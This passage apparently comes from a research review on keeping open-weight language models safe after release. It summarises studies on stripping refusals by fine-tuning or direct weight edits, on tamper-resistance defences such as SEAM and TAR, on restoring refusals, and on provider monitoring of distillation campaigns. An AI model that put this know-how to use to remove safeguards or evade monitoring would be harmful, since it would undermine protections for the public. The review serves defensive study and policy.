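A newer method, SEAM, aims to set the model's weights so that any fine-tuning that makes the model more harmful also makes it worse at everything else. An attacker who removes the model's refusals should then be left with a model too weak to carry out harmful requests.

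The TAR paper reported that TAR was the first method to withstand the team's own demanding tests. O'Brien and colleagues later left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. They also cite two studies, one led by Xiangyu Qi, whose earlier work showed how easily fine-tuning removes refusals. Both studies found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

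Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether an attacker needs to fine-tune. They directly edited the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with and without the two defences, and measured how often it gave harmful answers on three standard tests.

| Model | Harmful answers before editing | Harmful answers after editing |
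|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 5% to 13% | 85% to 97% |
| With SEAM | 0% to 2% | 73% to 96% |
| With TAR | 4% to 29% | 26% to 62% |

SEAM barely helped. TAR did better, but the comparison is less reliable than it looks. On one test, the TAR model gave harmful answers 29% of the time before any editing, compared with 7% for the ordinary model. Another set of results in the same paper shows 68% and 77% for TAR on two of the tests after editing. Kuo and colleagues also counted a request as answered if any one of 96 edited versions answered it, so a single edited version would usually answer fewer requests. Both defences generally made the model worse at following ordinary instructions.

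Both methods prepare a model for an attacker who trains it to be harmful. But the model already has harmful knowledge from pretraining, so an attacker may only need to remove the refusals. Kuo and colleagues propose that developers also simulate direct editing during training. Doing so lowered the attack success rate by 10% to 20%. This is a modest gain against one more kind of attack, and an attacker can choose among many, including the nine that Hossain and colleagues tested.

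Unlearning has a similar record. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning tends to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best unlearning methods. The framework describes work on mathematically verified safety limits as promising but not yet demonstrated in frontier models.

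*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes a method meant to stop a released model from later learning a chosen capability from new data, while keeping the model's normal usefulness. If it worked, it would address the danger that Kaunismaa and colleagues demonstrated, in which an open model improves by training on a stronger model's harmless answers. The record of earlier methods is a good reason to wait for tests by other teams.

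### Putting refusals back

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, also restored refusals in unaligned models by making a small permanent edit to the weights. They ran each model on 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and calculated the average difference between its internal states for the two kinds. They then edited the weights so that the model's state always shifted slightly towards the one for harmful requests, a direction associated with refusing. This shift is like the fixed offset in West and Aydin's formula, but used to strengthen a safeguard.

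The unaligned models rarely refused anything, so the researchers had little to measure. They therefore told the models to refuse harmful requests during the measurements, and removed this instruction before testing. The table shows how often each model responded safely to 550 harmful requests.

| Unaligned model | Before the edit | After the edit | After an edit made without the temporary instruction |
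|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| 3 billion | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| 8 billion | 65.8% | 100% | 88.9% |
| 24 billion | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

Scores on six tests of general ability hardly changed, and the models still answered almost every harmless request. But three of the four models became less safe when the team omitted the temporary instruction. The edited models also remained easy to jailbreak. On the hardest jailbreak test, the 3-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 70.4% of the time, down from 96.7% before the edit. Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend using the edit alongside other defences.

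Ordinary safety training can also restore a model's safeguards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, removed the safeguards from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, then tried six ways of restoring them. They measured the results with 1,900 harmful questions and a majority vote of three judge models. One form of preference training restored the most safety overall, but it noticeably reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's general ability.

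The 9-billion-parameter model resisted most attempts to make it unsafe. Further safety training after those failed attempts sometimes made it less safe, so trying to repair an undamaged model may damage it. When the team alternated between removing and restoring safety, each round made both harder to do and made the model less capable.

Zhang and colleagues have in mind a company that wants to offer customers a model downloaded from a stranger. That company has good reason to test the model, restore its refusals if necessary and accept a small loss of ability. A school or a hosting service might do the same. But someone who chose an unaligned model because it rarely refuses has no reason to repair it, and nobody else can edit the copy on their computer. If a company published a repaired version, the user could ignore it or remove the refusals again.

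### Limiting what a safe answer gives away

The commercial developer fully controls the safe answer until the user receives it. The simplest defence is to leave more out of it, and a stock refusal adds no information about the withheld fact. But Glukhov and colleagues' theorem on information censorship suggests that this would most hurt honest users whose questions resemble a saboteur's.

It is less clear how much detail a developer could safely keep. A developer could find out by giving each draft answer to a small unaligned model and checking how many of the missing details it fills in correctly. Safe-completion training could then penalize answers that help the small model too much. No developer appears to have reported doing this, so the case for sparser outlines rests on theory and on related experiments with pairs of models.

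Filtering could help here as well, since a hosted model can't hint at a fact it hasn't learned. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train its hosted model on filtered data and connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only when serving trusted users. Filtered models make good use of supplied passages, which is a weakness in a downloaded model but would be useful here. A virologist with approved access would get full answers, while everyone else would get answers from the filtered model alone, which would contain much less sensitive knowledge.

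Providers can also look for patterns across requests. In the experiments that pair a safeguarded model with a weaker one, the user asks several related questions for each task or collects about a thousand answers for training, and a monitor could detect either pattern. OpenAI's September 2026 account of a distillation campaign shows that a provider can detect organized collection at least some of the time, but not how much goes undetected. A user who copies a single safe answer into a local model leaves no such pattern.

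The last measure is to limit the training of other models on a provider's answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues' results are strong evidence that such training is worth preventing, but not that a ban would prevent it. A provider can forbid the practice, close the accounts of customers it catches, and withhold the model's reasoning, which may contain more than the final answer does. But once someone has saved the answers, they can train a model on a computer that the provider cannot monitor.

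### Testing, staged release and hosting

The most important checks on an open-weight model come before release. One is to remove the model's safeguards deliberately and measure what it can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found little public evidence that leading open-weight developers did this thoroughly, and noted that Meta generally published no figures for dangerous capabilities. Meta has since published such figures for its 32-billion-parameter programming model.

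The result of a durability test depends on how hard the testers try to break the defence. Kuo and colleagues' work suggests that testers should edit the weights directly as well as fine-tune the model, because a model may resist one method and not the other. Even a thorough test can become outdated when people get better search tools or train the model on answers from a newer model.

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own service or to selected researchers, and publishes the weights later or never. This gives testers time to find problems while the developer can still fix them. The argument for staged release is mostly common sense, since it is hard to measure the harm that a delay prevented. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can then remove. This could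 give developers an option between publishing the whole model and withholding it, because they could release the reduced version and keep the full one for trusted users.

Websites that host models can delete unaligned ones, but copies usually survive elsewhere. About half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted came from three accounts. Rules aimed at those accounts would affect more of the supply than deleting originals one by one. The effect might not last, because compressing a model is routine work that others could take over. Closing one of the three accounts would also remove thousands of ordinary models, because unaligned models are only a small part of its collection.

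The services that install models may be a better place to intervene. In 10a Labs' survey of applications built on unaligned models, 43% mentioned one popular installation service in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of unaligned models powered 30% of the applications, largely because that service offered it by default. Removing the family from the service would probably deter some casual users, but it would not stop people who are willing to download a file themselves. Some of the demand is commercial. One company paid for its own unaligned model, and other people then published 73 copies of it.

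### Whether to release the weights

The main argument for restricting release is that a release can't be undone. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, warn that without better safeguards, open-weight models may keep spreading the dangerous abilities of frontier models a few months after those models appear. They conclude that controlling access to some biological models, or to the data needed to retrain them, may be necessary. This is a research conclusion, not British government policy. Controlling the data looks particularly promising because their models learned little about a family of viruses without data from that family.

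Openness has large benefits too. Kuo and colleagues mention privacy, customization and research, and O'Brien and colleagues add transparency and less concentration of power. Most of the research on tampering was possible only because outsiders could download and examine models. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, says that open weights let researchers around the world improve models and fix their flaws, but that nobody can recall all the copies of a model once it is public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats open release as a contribution to research and innovation, but argues that developers who choose it have a duty to invest in safeguards that survive modification.

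The case for restricting a new open model depends largely on what it would add to those already available. Withholding an 8-billion-parameter model that knows no more than its predecessors would inconvenience many honest users and barely affect anyone else. The case is much stronger for the first open model that can reliably supply hazardous details its predecessors get wrong.

A single country could not enforce such a restriction everywhere. 10a Labs found that models from Chinese developers were the basis for 1% of new unaligned releases in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Since then the share has stayed between 43% and 51%. If either American or Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, people who make unaligned models could carry on with models from the other country.
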